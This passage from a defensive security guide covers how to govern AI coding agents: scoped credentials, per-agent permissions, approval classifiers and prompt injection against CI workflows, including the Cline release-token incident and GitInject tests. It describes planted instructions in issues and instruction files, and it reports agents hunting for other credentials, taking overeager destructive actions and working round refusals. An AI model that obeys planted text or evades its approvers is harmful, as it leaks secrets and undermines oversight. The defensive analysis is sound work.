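This matters less if the agent can reach other logins, since agents have searched for other credentials when their own failed. The file rules in the previous section should hide the developer's saved logins from the agent.

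### What the Five Eyes agencies and NIST ask for

The Five Eyes guidance is specific about agent identity and credentials. The main points for a coding agent are:

- Each agent has its own identity, with its own keys or certificates.
- The organisation keeps a register of agents, compares it regularly with the agents actually running, and denies access to any agent or key not on it.
- Credentials expire when the job is complete.
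- High-impact actions require a credential issued at that moment.
- Agents cannot change their own privileges, and any unapproved handover of authority to another agent needs an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

An organisation can adopt these recommendations in stages. A small company could start with the register and expiring credentials, which need little new technology, and add cryptographic proof for each request once its tools support it.

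*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST concept paper from February, consists mostly of questions, such as how an organisation can limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. It proposes a project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents, including those used for automated software development, and sets no requirements.

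It drew more than 600 responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, lists a summary of those comments and an online resource hub, and still invites feedback. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order told US agencies to use in place of "AI", so anyone searching for newer NIST documents needs both terms.)

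NIST is also planning sets of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists both as proposed uses but includes no draft for either. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) found that agent identity and scoped credentials were among the most common requests in responses to a separate NIST request for information. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security practices still apply to agents but need adapting.

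A supplier that claims to meet "NIST's standard for agent credentials" is therefore claiming to meet a standard that doesn't exist yet. The August post is the clearest indication of what NIST will recommend. Under the approach it describes, agents would have their own identifiers and credentials, linked to the person or system operating them, and tightly scoped tokens that change as the work does. According to the post, the standards needed to begin, such as OAuth 2.0 for granting limited access and SPIFFE for identifying software, are already available.

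### Different permissions for each agent in a job

A token for one job may still grant more access than any single step needs. Coding tools increasingly divide work between agents, for example with one running the tests and another editing the code. If both have the whole job's permissions, an instruction planted in the test output can make the testing agent change the code.

CapScope, a research prototype, gives each agent different permissions. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, describe the process:

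1. Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes it as the upper limit for the whole task.
3. When the coordinating agent hands work to another agent, the program grants only requested permissions that fall within that limit, plus any it considers necessary for the role.
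4. Before every tool call, the program checks the permissions of the agent that made it, and blocks the call if none applies.

Each permission is a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is a type of action (read, write or execute) and *φ* is a test of the target, such as "this path is inside the source folder". The program allows a call only if the agent holds a permission of the right type whose test accepts the target. A permission (*e*, *φ*′) may be derived from a broader one (*e*, *φ*) only if *φ* accepts every target that *φ*′ accepts. An agent can therefore receive write access to one file from a permission that covers the whole folder, but not the reverse.

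CapScope blocks any action outside the agent's permissions, even if the model follows planted instructions. It doesn't try to detect those instructions.

Bouras and colleagues tested the prototype on five small Python repairs. They planted instructions in the README, AGENTS.md, a skill file, a source comment and the test output. They ran every combination three times under four sets of rules, using the model qwen3.5-flash.

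| Rules | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the whole task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions barely helped because the planted instructions were for ordinary actions, such as editing a project file. A policy written for the task did better, but it had to allow source code edits, and every agent shared it. Under CapScope, the model still attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, so most of the improvement came from the permission checks rather than the model's judgement.

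All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues explain that a step can be given wider permissions than it needs. They also explain that planted text can influence how the coordinating agent describes a step, and so which permissions the next agent gets. An attacker can't use planted instructions to exceed the limit fixed at the start, but can use them to exploit any permission within it.

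The average time more than doubled, partly because the model often repeated requests that the program had blocked. The median was 208 seconds, and five runs reached the 15-minute limit. In two of the seven failed repairs, the prediction had left out write access that the repair needed. A person could have approved the missing permission if the test had allowed it.

The test was small, using one model and projects with one bug each. A large migration that touches hundreds of files would be harder to predict from file names and would probably need more exceptions. CapScope also can't guarantee that a permitted command, such as a test run, is safe, so the agent still needs a sandbox.

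The prototype controls files and commands but not network credentials, though an organisation can divide its tokens in the same way. For a bug report, one agent could have a token that only reads issues, and another a token that can write to one branch. The Five Eyes guidance similarly recommends separate roles for agents that coordinate, read and act. Text passed between the agents is still untrusted, so the second agent's token has to be safe even if the first agent has been manipulated.

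### A rule for each kind of API call

One API often offers both harmless and disastrous operations. The policy can start by sorting operations according to how easily someone could undo them.

| Operation | Can someone undo it? | Rule for the agent's credential |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Nothing changes, but nobody can take back leaked data | Allow for named resources, and keep private data away from public input |
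| Write | Usually, if the system keeps old versions | Allow on a separate branch or in a draft, with no access to the main branch |
| Publish | Partly: the company can withdraw a release but not the copies people downloaded | Keep the credential in a release process that the agent cannot control |
| Pay | Only if the recipient or the bank cooperates | Use a proxy that fixes the payees and a maximum amount, and have a person approve each payment |
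| Delete | Only from a backup that the same credential cannot delete | Leave out by default; if a job needs it, limit it to things that job created |
| Change permissions | The setting, yes; whatever anyone did with the extra access, perhaps not | Never grant |

Permission to publish packages should have a stricter rule than write access because other systems can run a bad release before a company withdraws it. Real systems ran the poisoned Python package from Anthropic's security test before the package index removed it.

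Changing permissions comes last because an agent that can edit its own access can give itself any of the permissions above, such as publishing or deleting. An agent that can edit a repository's protection rules can also remove the check on its own changes. An example configuration from GitHub enables tools that read issues, list commits and search code, and blocks those that delete a repository or change a branch's protection.

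An agent that can delete logs can remove evidence of its own actions, and no coding job requires that access. The Five Eyes agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

The names that services give their permissions don't always match these rows. On GitHub, for example, write access to a repository's contents also includes creating releases, so a token meant for editing code can publish. An administrator should read what each permission includes, then use the token on a test repository to attempt every operation the policy forbids. If one succeeds, the administrator needs a narrower token or a proxy that refuses the request.

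## Deciding who approves the agent's actions

A credential limited to one repository still lets an agent delete the wrong branch there, and a sandbox allows some harmful commands along with useful ones. Someone or something therefore has to decide whether each action within those limits runs. The approver can be a fixed rule, the developer who started the session, a permission classifier, or a second person outside the session. Most products combine at least two of these, so the policy has to specify which approver decides which actions.

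### What each approver knows

| Approver | Information available | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The command's text, the file path or the network address | Allows a harmless-looking command that does harm; blocks safe commands that fit a pattern |
| Developer at a prompt | The command, and what they wanted done | Approves out of habit or without understanding the command |
| Permission classifier | Part of the session's record, and the proposed action | Reads a vague request as consent; misses what a script will do |
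| Second person outside the session | Whatever the request shows | Knows little about the task; may trust a colleague too readily; takes longer |

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, regardless of the hour or how persuasive a README is. Problems usually come from the exceptions developers add to avoid prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed every command that starts with an interpreter such as Python. Since Python can start any other program, this allows almost everything. OpenAI found the same habit among a sizable minority of its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) also mentions a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions. Claude Code ignores such broad rules in auto mode, but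 they apply again when the user leaves it.

Classifiers differ in what they receive. Claude Code's classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier, and leaves out tool output because it can contain planted instructions. Without tool output, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a real list or made it up. Codex's reviewer also gets tool output and the agent's visible messages, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. This gives it more context, some of which may come from an attacker.

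Codex's reviewer and Claude Code's classifier also check different actions. The reviewer handles requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly requests to cross the sandbox boundary. The classifier checks most shell commands, but not edits to files inside the project.

A second person has no deadline that depends on the agent's task, so they are less likely to approve an action just to keep the task moving. This argument is based on reasoning rather than a measured catch rate, because Anthropic's study of human reviewers did not include this arrangement.

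### How well developers catch dangerous commands

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts are for safe commands. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they don't approve every kind of request automatically.

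To measure how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The firm recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the catch rate of auto mode's classifier stayed flat.

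Using both approvers would have helped little. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have caught 943, or just under 90%. A tired developer is therefore a weak backup for a classifier, at least for commands like these.

The study has important limits:

- The testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so a mistake would have cost them nothing. A developer guarding a live database may read more carefully.
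- Anthropic was measuring its own product, which it was about to make the default.
- Each session had one planted command, and an obvious one. The result may not hold for subtle dangers.
- Anthropic did not report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier refused.

For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of how much a careful engineer would catch. The decline during sessions is harder to dismiss, because the testers had nothing at stake early on either. However, people with long sessions may have been less careful to begin with.

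Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. A model also graded the harm.

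*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the command. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described refusing several requests and then seeing the agent continue another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

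### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had overeagerly attempted in real sessions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff.

The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, about nine of them misses. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate is based on far more data.

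Anthropic balances missed dangerous actions against false alarms with a two-stage check. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about what the first one flagged. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. The second stage removes most of those false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

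On Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to the 7% mentioned earlier after Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether a repository is public. Part of that improvement came on attacks Apollo had already shown to Anthropic. Results on a separate set that Anthropic never saw are better evidence. There, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

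OpenAI reports similar results for Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues found that it denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections aimed at running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. OpenAI's testers still found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Auto-review also did worse in the Trajectory Labs evaluation.

### Why an independent test found 81% misses

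Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, reported a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's. They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clean up build files, in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

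Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode stopped 27 of 142 unauthorised actions. Of the 115 it let through, the classifier had checked and approved 64. The other 51 were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. When the expected command-line tool was missing, the agent often got the same result by editing a file.

File edits explain only part of the gap, because the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did check. The rest probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 cases were dangerous actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, so a person had already noticed something wrong. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so telling them apart might depend only on which of two similar jobs the user meant. They describe the difference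 as "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction".

Neither figure is a general miss rate. The 17% is for noticeable overreach inside one company, and the 81% is for the worst case with vague instructions. The test also dates from April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In that test, the classifier also raised many false alarms, blocking 31.9% of the authorised actions it checked.

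The policy should tell developers to word requests precisely, giving the job number when they ask an agent to cancel a job and listing the branches they want deleted. Project folders shouldn't contain files that control live systems, because the classifier won't review edits to those files.

### Judging a command without seeing its effects

A command's text may not reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a build command that deletes old output in one project and the source code in another. The steps are in a separate file, so an approver who sees only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

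Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and a harmless version of each with the same request and command. When auto mode decided what to run, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% when a different agent program ran every command without approval. The classifier was a small OpenAI model, so the figure does not measure how well Anthropic's own classifier works. Even so, the result shows that an approver can do little when a tool hides the danger.

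Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command on a copy of the environment with no network. It records which files changed, which credentials the command read and which addresses it tried to contact. A model then decides whether those effects fit the task. Used inside Claude Code with the same classifier model, Caper reduced the rate of harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. Stricter judgement without this evidence was much less useful. Given the full conversation but no record of effects, the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1% when it had the record.

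Caper is a research prototype, and its tests did not include an attacker who knew about it. A hostile program could run harmlessly during the trial and do damage later. Still, the experiment suggests that approvers, whether models or people, should see a program's effects whenever a trial run is possible.

### AI Now's objection and the labs' answer

The AI Now Institute argues that neither classifiers nor human approvers solve the problem. Its Friendly Fire attack got past the classifiers in Claude Code and Codex. The institute also discourages returning approvals to a developer, because people under time pressure trust the machine too much and stop reading approval prompts. In its view, the agent can then still run arbitrary code, with a person only nominally in control. Anthropic and OpenAI had not answered a request for comment when ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*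 covered the research in July.

Anthropic compares the classifier with what developers do in practice, which is often to switch approvals off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. For those users, a classifier that misses 17% is a large improvement, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully. OpenAI likewise presents Auto-review as an addition to a good sandbox and says it is "not a deterministic security guarantee".

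The two sides mostly disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The labs don't deny that a prepared attacker can get through, as AI Now has shown. They have evidence that classifiers stop more harm than typical users do, but that doesn't help an organisation that cannot tolerate a single failure. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant confirmation, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study would still have run, and he wants more independent tests.

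Most companies can sensibly use a classifier to approve routine actions, but it should never be their only protection against irreversible harm.

### One day of 10,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents attempt 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them are dangerous. For comparison, in a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 needed review and Auto-review denied 7, but not every denied action is dangerous and some approved ones may be.

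An approver with miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f* lets through 10 × *m* dangerous actions and stops 9,990 × *f* safe ones. The table also assumes that a fixed list of forbidden actions matches 6 of the dangerous actions and 50 safe ones, and that a second person reviews those 56 actions and catches 5 of the 6 dangerous ones.

| Approver | Dangerous actions let through | Safe actions stopped |
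|---|---|---|
| Fixed list that blocks outright | 4 | 50 |
| Developer at a prompt, average catch rate of 13.6% | 8.6 | Up to about 300 |
| Developer after 50 prompts, catch rate of 5% | 9.5 | Up to about 300 |
| Classifier, with 17% misses and 0.4% false alarms | 1.7 | 40 |
| Second person, reviewing only what the list picks out | 5 | None, but 50 have to wait |

The figure of 300 false alarms for the developers is based on the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users reject. Many of those rejections probably mean that the user wanted something done differently, so 300 is an upper limit. Even if 100 developers shared the work, each would see 100 prompts a day, twice the number at which the testers' catch rate had fallen to 5%.

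The classifier's 40 false alarms are less disruptive than they seem, because Claude usually finds another way to proceed after a block. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The classifier does best in the table, but it still lets through 1.7 dangerous actions a day, or about 425 over 250 working days. If all 10 daily dangerous actions came from vague requests like those Ji and colleagues wrote, about 8 a day would get through.

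The classifier should still check every action when a second person reviews the listed ones. Using both reduces the number let through to about 0.9 a day, assuming their mistakes are unrelated, which the tester study gives some reason to doubt.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because it uses up the reviewer's attention. At the rates in the tester study, a reviewer past 50 prompts would have to see more than three times as many dangerous commands as a fresh reviewer to stop the same number.

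### Actions that need a named person

The companies interviewed in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) use auto mode for most work but still have people check some actions. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each step by hand when an agent touches production infrastructure. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer reads the agent's code reviews before they go to colleagues. Garner Health's platform engineering manager has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

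The list below combines those choices with the irreversible operations from the previous section. Each action needs approval from a specific person, because a request sent to a whole team is easy for everyone to ignore.

| Action | Who decides | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a package or release | The release owner, who did not start the session | The exact commit and everything that changed since the last release |
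| Changing production systems or data | The service's owner | The affected resources and a tested way back |
| Deleting anything the job didn't create, or overwriting shared history | The owner of the data | Each item, and whether a backup exists |
| Paying or committing money | The budget holder | The payee, the amount and the reason |
| Changing access rights, credentials, monitoring or the agent's own limits | A security administrator, who makes the change by hand | The present setting and the proposed one |
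| Sending company code or data to a new outside destination | The owner of the data | The files, the recipient and who will be able to read them |
| Sending a message in an employee's name | That employee | The full text and the recipients |

A small company may have one person in several of these roles, but someone outside the session should still approve releases and production changes, because the developer waiting for the result has the most reason to say yes.

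Fixed rules should trigger these requests, because a classifier might classify the action as one the user has already consented to. Where possible, the agent should also lack the credential for the action, so that a gap in the rules does little harm. Neither vendor's default covers the whole list, so an administrator has to add the rest. Codex, for example, always requests approval before a destructive call to a connected tool, but only if the tool labels the call as destructive.

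### Writing a request that people will read

Most approval prompts show a single line of command text. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) rates this format among the least informative, and plans and previews of file changes as the most informative. An action may also look harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, uploading a file is routine unless the agent copied the contents from a private repository ten steps earlier.

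One of the incidents in Anthropic's internal log began with a request to "clean up old branches", after which the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. A useful request for approval might read:

> **Delete 14 branches from the shared billing repository**
> **What Alice asked for:** "clean up old branches"
> **What would be lost:** 3 branches contain work that exists nowhere else
> **Can someone undo it?** Only if a colleague still has a copy
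> **Safer option:** delete the 11 branches already merged into the main version

The program that runs the agent should write each approval request from its own records, because a hijacked agent could describe a harmful action as harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks, as well as attacks that deliberately tire the reviewer with requests.

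Approval should cover only the exact action shown, and only once. Codex's override for denied actions works this way, allowing one retry that its reviewer checks again. If nobody answers a request, the action shouldn't run. After a refusal, the agent should stop and ask what the person wants rather than look for another way to get the same result.

These requests should also look different from routine prompts and arrive rarely. If a reviewer gets dozens a day, the organisation should tighten the sandbox or remove the task that produces them. It can check whether reviewers still read the requests by repeating Anthropic's test on a small scale. After telling staff that such tests happen, an administrator can replace one request every month or so with an obviously dangerous one that cannot run. If the reviewer approves it, the organisation should reduce the number of requests or rewrite them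 before giving agents more freedom.

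## Running agents on issues and pull requests from outsiders

An agent on a developer's laptop starts when an employee gives it a task, but on a public project a stranger can start one by filing an issue. Many projects use agents to label new issues, look for duplicates and review pull requests. These agents usually run in a CI pipeline such as GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. A workflow file in the repository specifies which event starts a job and what the job may do.

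Handling issues and pull requests from outsiders is the most exposed of the common agent jobs. Anyone with a free account can write the text the agent reads. The job runs unattended, so no developer sees what the agent is about to do, and the same pipeline often holds the credentials used to publish the project's releases.

Nakibly and Babo found 43 hidden attacks in their search of GitHub, 39 of them in issues. Twenty-four of the 43 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts new issues. Nine named tools or output fields that appear only in the project's workflow, so the attackers must have read it first. In July 2026, for example, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report on Google's Gemini CLI project. It contained a hidden comment with instructions for the project's duplicate-finding agent to put the job's GitHub token where a later step might publish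 it.

Attackers have many possible targets. In September 2026, *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) counted about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's agent, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's.

### How an issue title could reach Cline's release credentials

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about 5 million installations. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow that ran Claude whenever anyone opened an issue. Less than three weeks earlier, Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, from the security firm Aikido, had warned about this kind of set-up and reported it at at least five Fortune 500 companies and in Google's Gemini CLI repository.

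Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found Cline's flaw, describes it in *Clinejection* (2026), and Cline gives its own account in Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026). Any GitHub user could start the agent, which could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages. Its GitHub token could only read the repository and write to issues, and the job held no publishing credentials.

But the job shared a cache with Cline's nightly release job. A cache stores downloaded files so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. On GitHub, any workflow that runs on a project's main branch can write to that branch's cache, even if the workflow file never mentions caching.

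| Step | What made it possible | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue starts the agent | The workflow accepted every GitHub account | Let only maintainers start an agent with these tools |
| The issue's title leads the agent to install a package, which runs its own code | The agent had a shell | Give a triage agent no shell |
| That code replaces files in the cache | Triage and release jobs shared the cache | Use no cache in release jobs |
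| The nightly job loads the files, and the attacker's code copies the publishing tokens | The tokens were long-lived | Issue a token for each release that expires soon afterwards |
| The attacker publishes to ordinary users | Nightly tokens could also publish normal releases | Use a separate package and account for nightly versions |

Khan reproduced only the start of this route, using a copy of the repository. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions planted in the title in every attempt. The events at the real project took eight weeks.

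| Date | Event | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow | A security review of every new workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately; three more attempts to reach Cline by 7 February get no useful reply | A security inbox that somebody reads |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests tampering with the cache | An alert when a release job fails unusually |
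| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes but deletes the wrong npm token | Trying the old token to confirm that it no longer works |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials | The same test, on every token |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone uses the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool | Short-lived tokens |
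| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, then withdraws its support for 2.3.0 and revokes the right token | For users, a one-day wait before adopting new releases |

The poisoned version was available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites StepSecurity's figure of roughly 4,000 downloads. The only change in the poisoned version was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, so the damage was slight. The attacker could have used the same token to publish a password stealer instead.

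Khan considers an issue the most obvious route for the intruder, but nobody has shown that the intruder came in that way. The failed jobs contain traces typical of a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had published.

Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but a nightly token could publish a normal release without it. After the clean-up, npm's management page showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one, which was still active. Cline now tests each revoked credential directly, publishes to npm without long-lived tokens, and has removed caching from its release jobs. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell in such a job is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

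### Novee's tests of the vendors' own repositories

The companies that build the agents made similar mistakes. Elad Meged of the security firm Novee tested the workflows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran on their own repositories, with the settings each vendor ships or recommends, and presented the results in August 2026. According to notes on his talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, he chose these vendors so that nobody could claim ignorance of how agents work.

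*Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that text in an issue led Anthropic's Claude Code to run an attacker's commands, which could let the attacker read files and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic fixed each flaw that Meged reported, and he then found another. He says in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) that each fix showed him where to look next. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), one flaw let the agent's web tool open any page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking permission. Some of those pages belong to strangers, so a request to one could leak secrets. Claude Code 2.1.163 fixed this.

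Meged tested the configuration that Google's documentation recommended for pipelines that handle untrusted input. Gemini CLI failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had set, so an attacker could steal credentials. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score, 10.0, and changed what the program trusts when it runs unattended.

At OpenAI, several stages of a job shared one working folder, so an instruction that an attacker got into AGENTS.md during one stage was loaded by Codex as trusted guidance in the next. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and now documents the file as an untrusted input. Other organisations that copied the older pattern have to separate the stages themselves.

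Underhill warns that other organisations could face the same risks because the vendors shipped similar default settings. In related findings, Microsoft (2026) reported that Anthropic's GitHub component could expose a workflow's secrets, and Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions* describes unsafe settings in projects with more than 200,000 GitHub stars combined.

Meged attributes the flaws to safety decisions that later steps invalidate. The harness approves a command because the command only reads a file, and a later step posts the output in a public comment. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together they publish a secret. He recommends following everything the agent writes, or can change, to the next stage that uses it and checking that stage's access. The next stage can also be an ordinary script. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities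 in GitHub Actions* (2026), a study of 1,033 AI-assisted components, treats this as a separate pattern, in which an outsider's text passes through the agent's output into a script.

### Eleven attacks on live workflows

GitInject is a free tool that tests such attacks on real GitHub workflows. For each run, it creates a temporary repository, submits the attack, checks what changed and deletes the repository. Isbarov and colleagues used it to try eleven attacks on five workflows from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran each combination five times and got the same result every time. At least one high-severity attack worked against every provider.

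Where the text was planted made the biggest difference. The standard component for copying a repository into a CI job also copies the files that a pull request adds, including instruction files. An outsider can therefore submit a CLAUDE.md file that the agent treats as guidance from its owner before anyone has accepted the change.

In one attack, the pull request added a flawed security module and a CLAUDE.md file with instructions for the reviewer to leave that sort of code to another team. Claude approved of the module's token handling. Without the CLAUDE.md file, it reported the flaw.

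Seven of the nine models tested followed both instruction-file attacks. Four of those seven had resisted every attack in the text of issues and pull requests, except one that only increases the owner's bill. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds, which suggests that using newer models helps. But an attack that failed in all five repeats could still have a true success rate as high as 43%.

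The researchers then measured what each defence costs, using five harmless review tasks and nine attacks.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't leave the GitHub token in the copied repository | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
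| All three together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| All three, and review only trusted authors' changes | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Every project should adopt the first defence, because it has no drawback. It takes one line in GitHub's standard checkout action, `persist-credentials: false`. The last row looks perfect partly because the filter blocks requests from authors outside the trusted list, and all nine attacks came from such authors.

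### Rules for the pipeline

1. **Limit who can start the agent.** Only accounts with write access should start an agent that has a shell, secrets or permission to change anything. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* describes this as the default in GitHub Agentic Workflows. A maintainer who approves a run without reading the submission restores the danger. The check itself can also fail: GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of Anthropic's component did not verify that a person had started it.
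2. **Treat code from forks as text.** A fork is a copy of a repository under someone else's account, and outsiders usually submit changes from one. GitHub withholds secrets from fork submissions under the `pull_request` trigger but supplies them under `pull_request_target`. Maintainers often choose the second because the agent needs a key to reach its model. A job that uses it should read the proposed change through GitHub's API, never run the fork's files, and load instruction files only from the main branch.
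3. **Make the agent's access read-only.** Its token should cover only that repository, as the section on credentials explains, and a separate job should post any result.
4. **Use no cache in release jobs.** Removing caching from the triage job is not enough, because the agent's code can write to the cache anyway.
5. **Start every run and every stage with a clean folder.** Notes left in public comments need the same suspicion. Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers, in 10 projects, that record approvals or skipped checks for the projects' own agents. Anyone who can comment can write an identical marker, so the workflow must check who wrote it.
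6. **Keep release credentials in a separate workflow.** No text or file from an outsider's job should reach it. Cline's release job was already separate, but the cache connected the two.
7. **Cap each run's time and the daily spending.** Otherwise an outsider can file issues simply to run up the model bill. In GitInject's tests, only refusing outside authors stopped this.

An administrator should try these rules on a real workflow in a throwaway repository. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulated benchmarks with live results and found that one missed 10 of 14 working attacks and the other two missed all 14. One reason was that the simulators had no saved tokens to steal.

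### A triage agent that still works

A maintainer could object that these rules remove much of what made the agent useful. Strangers file most of the issues on a popular project, so an agent that ignores strangers saves little work. The rules do rule out an agent that investigates every report with a shell, but sorting issues needs far less access. A triage agent could work like this:

1. When someone opens an issue, a script removes hidden comments, shortens the text to a fixed length and adds the project's labels and the titles of its open issues.
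2. The agent reads this material and the public code. It has no shell, web access or GitHub token, and it reaches the model through a proxy that holds the key.
3. It fills in a short form with suggested labels, possible duplicates and one of a few standard replies, such as a request for the software's version number.
4. A job that contains no model checks that the labels and issue numbers exist, then applies them. The next section covers this kind of staged output.
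5. If a maintainer wants someone to reproduce the bug, they add a label that starts a second agent on a disposable machine without credentials.

A project with 40 new issues a day would get all 40 sorted automatically. If five deserved further work, a maintainer would label those five.

A team that builds this in GitHub Agentic Workflows has to set `roles: all` to let strangers trigger the agent, which GitHub calls high risk in public repositories. The risk is acceptable here because the agent can't install anything or touch the cache. The issue title from the Cline case might still mislead the agent, but the likely harm is a wrong label or an irrelevant reply, which a maintainer can correct in seconds. A planted instruction could also make the agent mark a real bug as a duplicate, so the agent shouldn't be able to close issues.

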